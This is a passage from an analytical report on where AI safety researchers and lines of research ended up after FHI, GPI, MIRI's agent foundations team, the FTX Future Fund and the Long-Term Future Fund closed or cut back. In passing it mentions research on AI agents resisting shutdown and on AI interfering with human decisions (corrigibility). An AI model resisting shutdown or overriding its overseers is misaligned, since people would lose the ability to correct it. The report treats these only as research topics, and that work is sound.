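The range for 2024 is narrower because it leaves out the people who are hardest to follow, which doesn't make it better evidence. A list from that year includes no governance team and few if any of the research scholars from before the freeze. It also omits Cotton-Barratt, Singh and Kulveit, who all left after the freeze began and so count as displaced, whatever their reasons. Ough gives no later post for any of the three.

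The people who remained were also unusually senior. Bostrom founded the institute, and Sandberg, Ord and Drexler were among its early recruits. Only Hammond had arrived as late as 2019. We would expect this if most junior researchers had already left, but a journalist is also more likely to name senior people.

If the prior-decline account is right, a staff list from before the trouble should show more people leaving the field than a list from the closing day. FHI may be an exception, because the largest group to leave early, the governance team, continued its work elsewhere. Suppose that the team had ten members who all stayed in the field, and that 60% of the other 30 staff also stayed. The 2019 list would then show 28 of 40 people staying, or 70%. A later list without the governance team would show only 60%, if the people on it stayed at the same rate as those other 30.

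The main uncertainty is what became of the junior researchers. Sandberg says that those FHI lost to the freeze have since gone on to great things. Ough counts dozens of alumni at leading AI companies, think tanks and related government agencies. These remarks suggest that former staff have done well, but neither Sandberg nor Ough says what share stayed in AI safety.

The institute had high turnover among its researchers, so dozens could be a large or a small share of its alumni. Some of the best-known examples had left long before the freeze, including Jan Leike, who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

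The Research Scholars Programme would be the best place to look, because it took in young researchers on identical terms and then had to stop, but figures on what its scholars did next are hard to find. Ough names two former scholars. Moorhouse is at Forethought. Cremer became a critic of FHI's approach, and told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. Ough doesn't say what Cremer works on now. A count of destinations can't distinguish people who turned against an institute's ideas from people who lost their place in it.

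### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI opened in 2018 and studied how to do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology. It dealt with the same faculty as FHI and had offices in the same building, but its work looked more like ordinary academic research. In both his article and his book, Ough noted that GPI had survived the bureaucracy that ended FHI. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

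GPI has given no reason for closing. Perhaps no institute of this kind could have lasted in that faculty, however well it was run, which would weaken the case against FHI's management. But a decision by a funder or by GPI's own leaders would explain the closure just as well. Ough mentions no hiring freeze at GPI and no quarrel with the faculty, so there is nothing to suggest that its staff left gradually beforehand.

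Most of GPI's work was not AI safety. Its closing page lists roughly 100 philosophy papers, 13 of them under the heading "Risks From Artificial Intelligence". Far more are about population ethics, the value of the distant future and how to make decisions when the stakes are huge but the odds are tiny. Even including the economics and psychology papers on AI and the work on whether AI systems could be conscious, at most about a fifth of the whole list is about AI.

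Several of the 13 papers are by Elliott Thornley on the "shutdown problem", which is how to design an AI agent that will not resist being switched off. Two are by David Thorstad, who argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself into superintelligence and questions what some theorems about power-seeking AI establish.

Five people whom the Global Priorities Institute marks as its staff wrote or co-wrote these papers: Thornley, Thorstad, Adam Bales, Hilary Greaves and Bradford Saad. The page doesn't list their later jobs, so it doesn't show how many of them stayed in AI safety. It also doesn't show who still worked at the institute in July 2025, and some of them may have left years earlier.

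GPI does report on one group of its alumni. It lists 14 placements from its predoctoral programme in economics, which prepared graduates for doctoral research. Two alumni went to Chicago, two to the London School of Economics, and others to universities such as Stanford, Columbia and MIT. That is a strong academic record, but it covers the programme's whole life, so it is little evidence of how people fared when the institute closed.

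The counting rule would classify an economist at Chicago as doing unrelated work and therefore count them as an exit, which makes no sense for someone who never worked on AI safety. For a mixed institute like GPI, the starting cohort should include only people who worked on AI safety before the closure. The same restriction would arguably remove Sandberg from the FHI count. Of the four others Ough names at the end, two stayed and two are unresolved, so the share that stayed would rise from 40–80% to 50–100%.

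One GPI philosopher, William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, is at Forethought, an organization working on AI, alongside Ord and Moorhouse. His papers on GPI's list are mainly about moral uncertainty and the long-term future, so if anything he moved towards AI safety. But Ough describes him as employed by both organizations while GPI was still open, so the closure can't have caused the move.

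## Does the research outlive its team? The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stayed open, but its leaders stopped supporting one of its lines of research in late 2020 and another in 2024. Very little of the first is public. The second, a mathematical theory known as agent foundations, still has researchers and students, although one mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI now campaigns for the genetic engineering of human embryos.

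### What agent foundations is

Researchers in agent foundations try to work out mathematically what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. The usual models of a decision-maker place it outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard, and assume that the possibilities it considers include the truth. Neither assumption is safe for a real AI system, which is part of the world it reasons about, is far smaller than that world, and might be able to rewrite itself. Two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, set out the resulting problems in the series "Embedded Agency".

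In 2020, MIRI singled out two newer pieces of this work. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive, whereas older models took it as given. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

Demski's main research programme is on "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it preserves certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe, when it can modify itself or build a successor. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the bottleneck is self-trust, because an agent can't predict in detail what something as intelligent as itself will do.

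Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows why self-trust is hard. Suppose an agent accepts a successor only after proving that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same mathematics, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By the theorem, an ordinary system of arithmetic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P. A system that could prove its own reliability for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

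Few employers would pay for such work, because it yields no product and an AI company can't use it to test its next model. MIRI often sent applicants who didn't fit to Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In a strategy update from early 2024, MIRI called its own research niches "far more unusual and constrained" than Redwood's. A university could hire people to study tiling agents, but probably only if their publications suited an existing department.

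### The research push that MIRI kept private

In 2017 MIRI made a more engineering-heavy programme its main focus while continuing its work on agent foundations. Staff on the new programme looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of cognition that people could inspect. Soares hoped to find a practical basis for safe AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the gradual numerical adjustment that companies use to train their models. MIRI kept most of the results private by default.

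In December 2020, Soares declared that this research had "largely failed". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a search for "new angles of attack".

MIRI said the people who left afterward did so because it had moved away from lines of work "they were particularly suited for". This fits the suspicion that narrow specialists adapt less easily than generalists when their project ends. But MIRI did not name them, and the "different work" they left for could have been at another safety organization or in an unrelated industry.

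Evan Hubinger, another researcher from that period, is easier to trace. MIRI highlighted his papers in 2020, and he later wrote a post called "Why I'm joining Anthropic", which appears in the show notes to Shapira's *He Leads a Top AI Research Program*. His case is weak evidence about the failed push, though, because his public work in 2020 was mostly about proposals for making systems built with ordinary machine learning safe, a subject AI companies hire for. MIRI didn't say whether he had also worked on the private programme.

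The cut is visible in MIRI's yearly spending, which fell by about 30% from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. These were the highest and lowest figures for 2019 to 2023, according to MIRI's funding update at the end of 2024. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

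An employee looked back on both lines of research in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, speaking only for themselves. They thought the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. The research push that failed had been the right bet, they said, but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". (The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so they may have meant only its last phase, or a successor to it.)

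Keeping the results private probably made that outcome more likely, because outsiders can't build on work that only former colleagues have seen. Anyone outside MIRI who shared Soares's remaining hope for the theory had very little to start from. A line of research can also end because it was wrong, but outsiders can't judge whether that happened here without reading the work.

### Why MIRI ended the Agent Foundations team

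MIRI began turning to policy in 2023. In the strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said this was because MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs had been the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

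This reasoning depended heavily on how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years. On that estimate, mathematics that might take decades seems a poor use of effort unless somebody first delays its arrival.

One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, published a signed dissent in the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards, which would have given the team's skills a new use under the new strategy. In the update, MIRI still promised to continue its alignment research programmes and expand the research team.

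About half a year later, in a newsletter dated 14 June 2024, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more pessimistic about such work producing results in time. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or offering it fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have run itself while MIRI handled its donations and legal affairs. MIRI rejected both options and did not explain why in the newsletter.

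A shortage of money can't have forced the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and planned to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, up from about $5.6 million in 2024. It was also hiring communications and policy staff, so the loss of a team could easily go unnoticed in its total headcount. However, MIRI was unsure whether the donors who had supported its mathematical research would also support its policy work, so it had some reason to be careful with its savings.

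The published objections came mainly from readers of the newsletter. One asked why an organization that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research that the pause was supposed to leave time for, and how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat". Someone on the MIRI side replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although the respondent thought it was good that the research existed. This only partly answers the first question, since fiscal sponsorship with restricted funding would have let other donors bear the cost.

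Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but didn't send it, having changed their mind after talking to the team. This reader now thought the researchers would be better off in an organization devoted to their own subject, where they could raise money and set their agenda without answering to leaders who doubted the work. A third reader thought the split might attract funders who disliked MIRI's politics. Both arguments depend on the new organization being formed. The reader who drafted the letter had been helping to arrange one for a few weeks and expected it to work for most of the researchers, but conceded that the team hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda.

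Unlike FHI's governance team, then, MIRI's mathematicians left on the same date but as individuals.

### What the move cost Demski

Demski wrote in his account of 8 August 2024 that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, where MIRI had written of "parting ways" with it. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. In the first half of the year, he had spent much of his research time on the decision process that ended the team, and then on grant applications and job-hunting. He had no funding yet and was mostly taking a break from worrying about it to get back to research.

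He was asking for donations, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty, but his dates agree with MIRI's. He did not argue against the decision in his post. He reported that several people, including some at MIRI, had advised him to continue roughly the same work. Presumably they valued the research even though MIRI would no longer pay for it.

Demski stayed in the field, so under the counting rule he is a success for the relocation account, but the rule leaves out the months he lost. Those months began before his salary stopped, so even a complete record of employment gaps would understate them. If several members of the team spent the spring of 2024 the same way, the research suffered well before anyone left.

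Demski also felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, and found it hard to see how it could benefit the world. Staff at MIRI had always had an idea that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he wasn't sure what. He thought secrecy also slowed research considerably by depriving researchers of feedback, though he noted that some at MIRI disagreed. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public.

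To bring in some money, Demski set up a Patreon page where supporters could subscribe to his work. One supporter promptly chose the $500 tier, according to a comment on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, but Demski did not expect subscriptions to become his main income. Another reader suggested applying through Manifund so that American donors could deduct their gifts from tax. He did get funding there, and *Understanding Trust project update* describes what he did with his funding in 2025. He had become independent shortly before the Long-Term Future Fund sharply reduced its grants.

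Demski may have had an employer again by 2026. The page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists him as a research scientist at an organization called AFFINE, but another MATS page lists him as independent. He still works on agent foundations.

### A mathematician who moved to genetics

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years and decided he was not smart enough to solve the alignment problem, and he doesn't think anyone alive is, Mother Jones (2026) reported. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes the technology will let parents have more intelligent children, some of whom might solve the problem when they grow up.

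In a spring 2025 funding application, Berkeley Genomics Project's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he wrote that he had studied the field for the past three years. His interest goes back to about 2022, two years before MIRI dropped the Agent Foundations team, so he didn't get the idea from the team's end. He may also have left MIRI before the team ended, as neither the magazine nor the application gives a date for his departure.

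Benson-Tilsen doesn't seem to have left the field for better pay, since his new project's funding seems less secure than the old one's. Asked how much money he had raised, he answered "$0" and added that he was "burning through my meager personal savings". He was seeking a salary for up to two years, plus money for contractors and events. Small donors then contributed, including Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000. Around the start of 2026, Benson-Tilsen's Manifund account held $79,517.

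Benson-Tilsen would dispute that he left, since he describes reducing the risk from AI as the project's ultimate purpose. According to a note in the 2024 strategy update, MIRI's leaders Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should stop attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence and pursue human cognitive enhancement first. In that sense, he acted on their advice more directly than MIRI did.

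The counting rule still puts him under another cause because it groups people by what they do, not why they do it. Kennedy gave a good reason for separating the two. He worried that the project might help people make AI more powerful as well as safer, and suspected that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann might have chosen to build AI. Children with exceptional minds could choose the same. They will also still be at school if powerful AI arrives within about nine years, as the median MIRI researcher expected in 2023.

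### Counting the people MIRI lost

MIRI named only Garrabrant in its announcement and referred to the rest of the team as "others", so there is no head count. The table covers four former MIRI researchers whose names are public. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician, also worked on agent foundations there.

| Person | Latest known work | Who paid after MIRI | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations; AFFINE or independent (2026) | Small donors and funding through Manifund; perhaps AFFINE | Safety work outside AI companies |
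| Scott Garrabrant | Independent research, according to MIRI's plan of June 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Sam Eisenstat | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Berkeley Genomics Project (2026) | Own savings, then small donors | Another cause |

One of the four stayed, one left and two are unresolved, so the share that stayed is between 25% and 75%. If Benson-Tilsen had already gone by June 2024, he doesn't belong in a count of the team that MIRI ended, and the range becomes 33% to 100%. Neither range says much. Garrabrant would count as staying if MIRI's announcement were enough, but it described a plan, and he has had more than two years to change it. (Anyone adding these figures to FHI's should also watch for Stuart Armstrong, who in 2020 was both an FHI researcher and a MIRI research associate.)

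### Keeping people and keeping a line of research

A research line continues if somebody still works on its open questions and builds on its earlier results, whether or not that person belonged to the original team. If Garrabrant had taken a job testing commercial AI models, he would have stayed in AI safety, but agent foundations would have lost one of its main theorists. Demski still worked on tiling agents after Benson-Tilsen moved to genetics.

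The clearest evidence that agent foundations has continued is that Demski has recruited people who never worked at MIRI. In spring 2025 he ran a project with four mentees at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of his paper "Understanding Trust", which he had drafted for ILIAD 2024, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. The group kept meeting weekly after the project ended, and a few other people joined. Demski was less successful at turning the recorded meetings into public videos, which he admitted he was bad at.

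The research has also changed since August 2024, when Demski's post gave two motives for studying tiling: to find out when AI systems will want to preserve their own safety properties, and when people can justifiably trust AI. In *Seeking Collaborators* he listed four. One of the additions was to use tiling as a model of corrigibility, which here means whether an AI would choose to interfere with human decisions.

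In one of his MATS streams, students model trust with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. They use one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and ask when the first should trust the second. Löb's theorem rules out a complete proof of an agent's own reliability, but an agent that works with probabilities doesn't need one, so this work naturally continues the older research.

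Researchers outside MIRI were already working on infra-Bayesianism before the team ended, so the theory did not depend entirely on MIRI's payroll. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in mid-2024 on a researcher who was applying the theory to quantum physics and on related work by MATS scholars. ALTER was separating this mathematical work from its other activities and hoped that a new British government funding stream would support the wider research community. The report is too early to show how infra-Bayesianism has fared since.

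It is harder to establish whether there is now more or less agent foundations research than before. MIRI's 2020 update highlighted about eight pieces of work in the area, including a journal article, a major revision of "Embedded Agency" and four write-ups that Demski had chosen from his own year. Demski worked on "Understanding Trust" from 2024 to 2025 with two new co-authors. This suggests that his output has slowed, which would be expected after he lost half a year and then had to raise his own salary. But MIRI was presenting its best work to donors in 2020, and a long paper may contain more than several blog posts. A fair comparison would need a count of all authors' papers in both periods.

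Much of the recent activity also depends on Demski. He supervised the AI Safety Camp project, wrote the paper with two of its participants and mentors the MATS students. If he took an unrelated job, the published theory would remain, but his students would lose their supervisor, and it isn't clear who would replace him. The research has continued without its institution, but it would be much less likely to survive if Demski left as well, at least until some of the new people can lead their own projects.

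Soares and Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still think they were right to end the team. They objected that the mathematics was too slow, and that people are still working on it two years later doesn't answer the objection. The unsent open letter gave a better answer. It argued that AI systems might one day speed up alignment research for a limited period, and that people would need to have theories ready to develop then. On that view, even a small group that keeps working on the questions and trains a few successors is worth funding. But someone has to fund it in the years before any such period begins, and by 2024 MIRI had decided not to.

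## Do other funders fill the gap? The FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

After MIRI dropped his team, Demski continued his research with money from small donors and from Manifund. Independent researchers like him depend on funders, which can also close. Two funds that supported many such researchers have ended since 2022.

The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in November 2022 and left many promised grants unpaid. Other funders stepped in to fund some of its grantees, though nobody seems to have published how many. The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate fund, announced its closure in August 2026 with about $3.7 million remaining and a successor open for applications. Its current applicants have faced much less disruption than the FTX grantees did, but the fund had already cut back heavily the year before.

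### How the end of a fund reaches a researcher

The counting rule starts from a staff list, but a fund has very few staff. Most of the people who depend on a fund are its grantees, who work at other organizations or independently.

A researcher with a promised grant may leave a job or start a degree before the money arrives. If the fund then fails, the researcher has new commitments and no income. Grants that have already been paid can also be at risk, because when a donor goes bankrupt, the people winding up its affairs may ask for gifts back to pay creditors. Cautious grantees won't spend money they might have to return.

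A fund's closure also affects people who never applied to it. Suppose a surviving fund gets 200 applications a year and can pay for 50. Another fund closes, and its 100 applicants now apply to the surviving one. If all the applicants are equally good, the acceptance rate falls from 25% to about 17%, and about 17 of the 50 grants go to the newcomers. That leaves about 17 of the surviving fund's usual applicants without grants they would otherwise have received, and none of them would appear on a list of the closed fund's grantees.

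### What the Future Fund had promised

The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, the crypto exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. The total had reached $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

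AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and about $20 million. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a much larger figure from the *New York Times*, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, leaving a little over $30 million for the others.

Even $20 million is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Of the fund's 262 grants, 119 (45%) were for less than $50,000, and these totaled only about $2 million, or roughly $17,000 each. Some paid a person's living costs. One grant of $42,600 covered a researcher's salary and computing for work on AI alignment, and a $37,500 grant supported one person's AI safety research. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 funded summer research by university students, mostly on AI safety.

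The fund was also unusually fast. It gave budgets to more than 100 outside "regrantors", who could recommend people they knew, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. In one case, the fund gave approval within a day, which let a law student choose biosecurity policy over a pending law firm offer. Beckstead and colleagues counted this as a success, and it probably was, but anyone who made a similar choice that autumn would have turned down the safer job just before the fund stopped paying.

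### November 2022

*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates the Future Fund team's resignation to Thursday 10 November. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) dates it to 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Time zones may explain the difference. The team wrote in its letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, that it could no longer process grants and that many "committed grants" would probably go unpaid.

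Neither Kahn nor Howcroft gives a total for the unpaid grants. The total awarded can't be used instead, because some recipients had already been paid and others never took the money. The data site Our World in Data, for example, had turned down an offer from the fund after the site's trustees made their own checks.

Howcroft describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October with a promised grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs. The money had not arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. His subject wasn't necessarily AI safety, so he may not belong in a count of the field's losses, but a doctoral student in AI safety would have had the same costs to cover.

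It is unclear how many people were in his position. An unnamed recipient told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. The fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 by June, so that estimate seems too high unless the fund made many more over the summer or the estimate includes students funded through another grantee. One grant, for instance, paid for a summer programme in machine-learning safety for up to 100 students.

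The best-known survey from the period, *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023), doesn't settle the question because it asked members of the effective altruism movement about their attitudes to the scandal, including their worries about reputational damage. Nobody seems to have surveyed the grantees about their work or income.

### Two years of possible repayment

Under US bankruptcy law, a court may order people to return money they received in the 90 days before the filing. For FTX, that period began in mid-August 2022. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month and said it might take legal action, though it didn't name the Future Fund. About a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger. None of those he spoke to had received a formal demand, and he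 expected many to wait.

Large organizations gave back more than the 90-day rule would suggest. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equalled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on risks to humanity's survival, also returned all its FTX money.

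A court-appointed examiner later found that FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. The lawyers pursued the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of recovering. In Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, however, a member of the funder's legal team said they knew of many grantees who had received less than $50,000 and were still sent repayment letters.

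*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for court claims passed in November 2024. Small grantees had therefore spent two years unsure whether they could keep their money. One commented that they had since donated the whole grant to charity. Another, subject to New Zealand law, was waiting for a six-year limit to run out but doubted that anyone would pursue such a small sum abroad.

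The mere possibility of a claim by the FTX estate could interrupt a grantee's work. Shortly after the collapse, a reader of a call for emergency applications pointed out that some organizations might not want to pay their employees with money they could have to return. The funder's records would still list such an organization as a paid grantee.

### What the other funders offered

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the obvious funder to fill the gap. It had no money in FTX, but Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its assets lost almost half their value over 2022.

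In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky said he expected to "raise our bar", meaning that applicants would need to offer more benefit per dollar. He also paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism for about a month. Open Philanthropy continued to honour existing grants and consider urgent requests, especially small ones. Even so, many researchers were looking for new money while the largest remaining funder was working out how much it could spend.

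Readers disagreed about whether raising the bar was right. One argued that the people and ideas were the same but there was less money, so each remaining dollar should achieve more. This reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could ask the former Future Fund team which of its grants had looked best, and start with those. Another replied that some of the projects shouldn't survive, and that giving people three months' money to move on would be a better use of funds than supporting a weak project for another year.

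The second reader's proposal separates the researcher from the project, which makes sense if the aim is to keep people in the field. But it assumes they can find something within three months.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited applications from anyone affected by FTX's collapse who worked in its focus areas. It warned that a sizeable fraction might be refused, though Open Philanthropy would take the benefits of continuity into account. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees, but doesn't give the number of recipients. If they received about $17,000 each, like the fund's smaller grantees, there would have been around 45 of them.

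That sum excludes the programme's other grants, including those to organizations, which appear elsewhere in its records. Five months after the call, a reader asked how much the programme had granted in total, and nobody seems to have answered there.

Nonlinear (2022), a small nonprofit, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 through a form that took under ten minutes. Its staff and individual donors provided the money. That amount could pay someone's rent for a few months while they waited for Open Philanthropy. Nonlinear later closed applications and referred people to the larger funders.

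Emergency grants therefore reached some of the people who needed them. But "career transition" could mean moving to another safety job or leaving the field, so even a list of the recipients' names would not show how many stayed.

### The Future Fund's own staff

Five people signed the resignation letter: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. MacAskill's position at Forethought counts as safety work outside AI companies. He was an Oxford professor when FTX collapsed, and Kahn describes him as an adviser to the fund, so he presumably kept his livelihood when he lost that role.

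We don't yet know what happened to the other four people, but their names are public, so a fuller search should settle most of these cases. For now, we can't usefully estimate the share that stayed in AI safety, because it could be anywhere from 20% to 100% if the cohort includes MacAskill and from 0% to 100% if it doesn't.

Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. Only about 15% of the fund's money had gone to AI by June, so a staff member who went on to work on pandemics wouldn't necessarily have left AI safety.

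### How the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Many went to individuals and new projects. The fund belonged to EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Its lead, Caleb Parikh, gave his reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that the other managers might not agree with all of them. Few others were making AI safety grants when the fund began, but several larger funders now run programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. He also thought that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge, so the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on that work. These people now had other things to do that seemed more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had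 just started Lightcone Commons, the pooled fund.

Parikh's last reason matters more for independent researchers. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. Over time he found himself limiting the grants he would consider. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for the Centre, but not one he wanted to make himself.

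The managers decided to split the remaining money as follows:

- about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, with much of it going through the first round of Lightcone Commons
- about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund

At the old fund's average grant size, the larger share would pay for about 65 grants.

If applicants had agreed to let the fund share their applications, they did not need to reapply. EA Funds passed most of these applications to Lightcone Commons and told the applicants. The old fund would also keep considering open applications for its remaining money, and it promised every applicant an answer.

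Lightcone had waived its fees on the transferred money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader pointed out that, because the field is so small, many of the grants would still go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it, but it is harder on researchers who have no friends on the panel.

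### What the successor will pay for

The Transformative AI Fund will mainly support technical AI safety, AI governance, field-building and forecasting. It may make a few grants on other questions, such as whether digital minds could be sentient. For now, it won't support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless it involves AI, so some people the old fund could have supported are no longer eligible.

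EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and doesn't foresee any above about $1 million. Individuals can apply at any time. The fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and plans to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why.

Its founders share much of the exit account's reasoning. They write that people who can't get funding in time might have to choose "safer options" such as a PhD or a secure job with less impact. They want to answer applications quickly, but have set no public target and warn of slower replies in the first few months. Their argument implies that some applicants will take those safer options until replies are fast enough.

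The new fund's founders also have a somewhat different view of what the field needs. They believe that far more money is coming and that too few organizations are able to spend it. They see plenty of programs for training people and too few for starting organizations. They therefore have a clearer reason to give someone $60,000 to found a research group than to give someone the same amount for another year of working alone on mathematics, although both are eligible.

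### Who loses when a fund closes in good order

In dollar terms, other funders have more than replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave about $4 million a year on average. Lightcone Commons, which is open to individual applicants, was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months.

The people most likely to have lost out needed a grant renewed before any successor fund existed. If the public count is complete, the Long-Term Future Fund cut at least 80 grants in 2025, leaving 20, before anyone announced a closure. The people who would have received those grants had no notice, and nobody transferred their applications to Lightcone Commons.

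The fall resembles the slow decline at FHI. Parikh doesn't explain it, but managers with higher priorities elsewhere and growing friction over grants to individuals would both likely slow a fund down.

Independent researchers on small grants also have more to lose from a change of funder than established nonprofits, which have a public record and staff who write applications. A researcher may have only the good opinion of one grantmaker who understood an unusual project. Parikh makes a similar point in explaining why he retired the old fund's name. He says its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and the new team should earn its own. That is fair to donors, but former grantees still have to persuade someone new.

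The opposite argument is that a long series of short grants was never a good way to employ anyone. Researchers with salaried jobs don't have to reapply every year, and there are now more such jobs. Losing a grant may just lead an engineer who tests AI models to make a sensible move to a salaried job sooner, but few employers offer work on agent foundations, as MIRI's former researchers found.

### When the money or the staff move on

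Open Philanthropy closed its funding for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that trains and supports people entering the field. Open Philanthropy said that its view of the groups' value hadn't changed, and that their organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give. The change took effect on the day of the announcement, but Kairos published its plans at the same time, so organizers had somewhere to apply from the first day. It is unclear what happened to the AI safety groups that weren't passed to Kairos.

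The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over management of the AI Safety Fund from the Meridian Institute. The fund pays for independent research with money from AI companies and other donors, but most of that money is now spent.

Coefficient Giving also closed one of its own research teams in mid-2025. The team had studied how to choose between efforts to prevent global catastrophes, including those from AI. Its former lead said, in answer to a forum user's question, that the team had never quite found its purpose. The grantmaking teams knew their own areas better, so it had ended up helping with their miscellaneous projects. The leadership decided that the team's members could be more useful elsewhere.

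Ozzie had heard that most of them moved to other parts of the organization. If so, few people lost their jobs when the team was dissolved, though its work ended. Another research team there wound down in the second half of the year because its members left for other roles. The former lead conceded that this left little capacity for pure research on catastrophic risks. No staff list is public, so the rule can't be used to count these people.

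### How much planning helps

The two funds ended under such different conditions that planning is only one possible reason why one ending went better.

| | FTX Future Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money awarded | About $160 million in roughly six months | Just under $35 million in nine years |
| Warning to grantees | A few days at most | None before the 2025 fall in grants; the 2026 announcement came with a plan |
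| Promised grants | Many probably unpaid | No reported defaults |
| Money already paid | Open to repayment claims until November 2024 | No reported claims |
| Live applications | Processing stopped | Still under consideration; most shared with Lightcone Commons |
| Successor | None | Transformative AI Fund, with about $0.9 million from the old fund |
| Other funders at the time | The largest had lost almost half its assets | Expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026 |

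The Long-Term Future Fund handled its pending applications well mostly because its managers had planned for them, by asking for permission to share them and having somewhere to send them. The fund avoided defaults and repayment claims more because it was solvent and its donors were not accused of stealing the money. The Future Fund's staff could not have changed where FTX's money came from by giving more notice.

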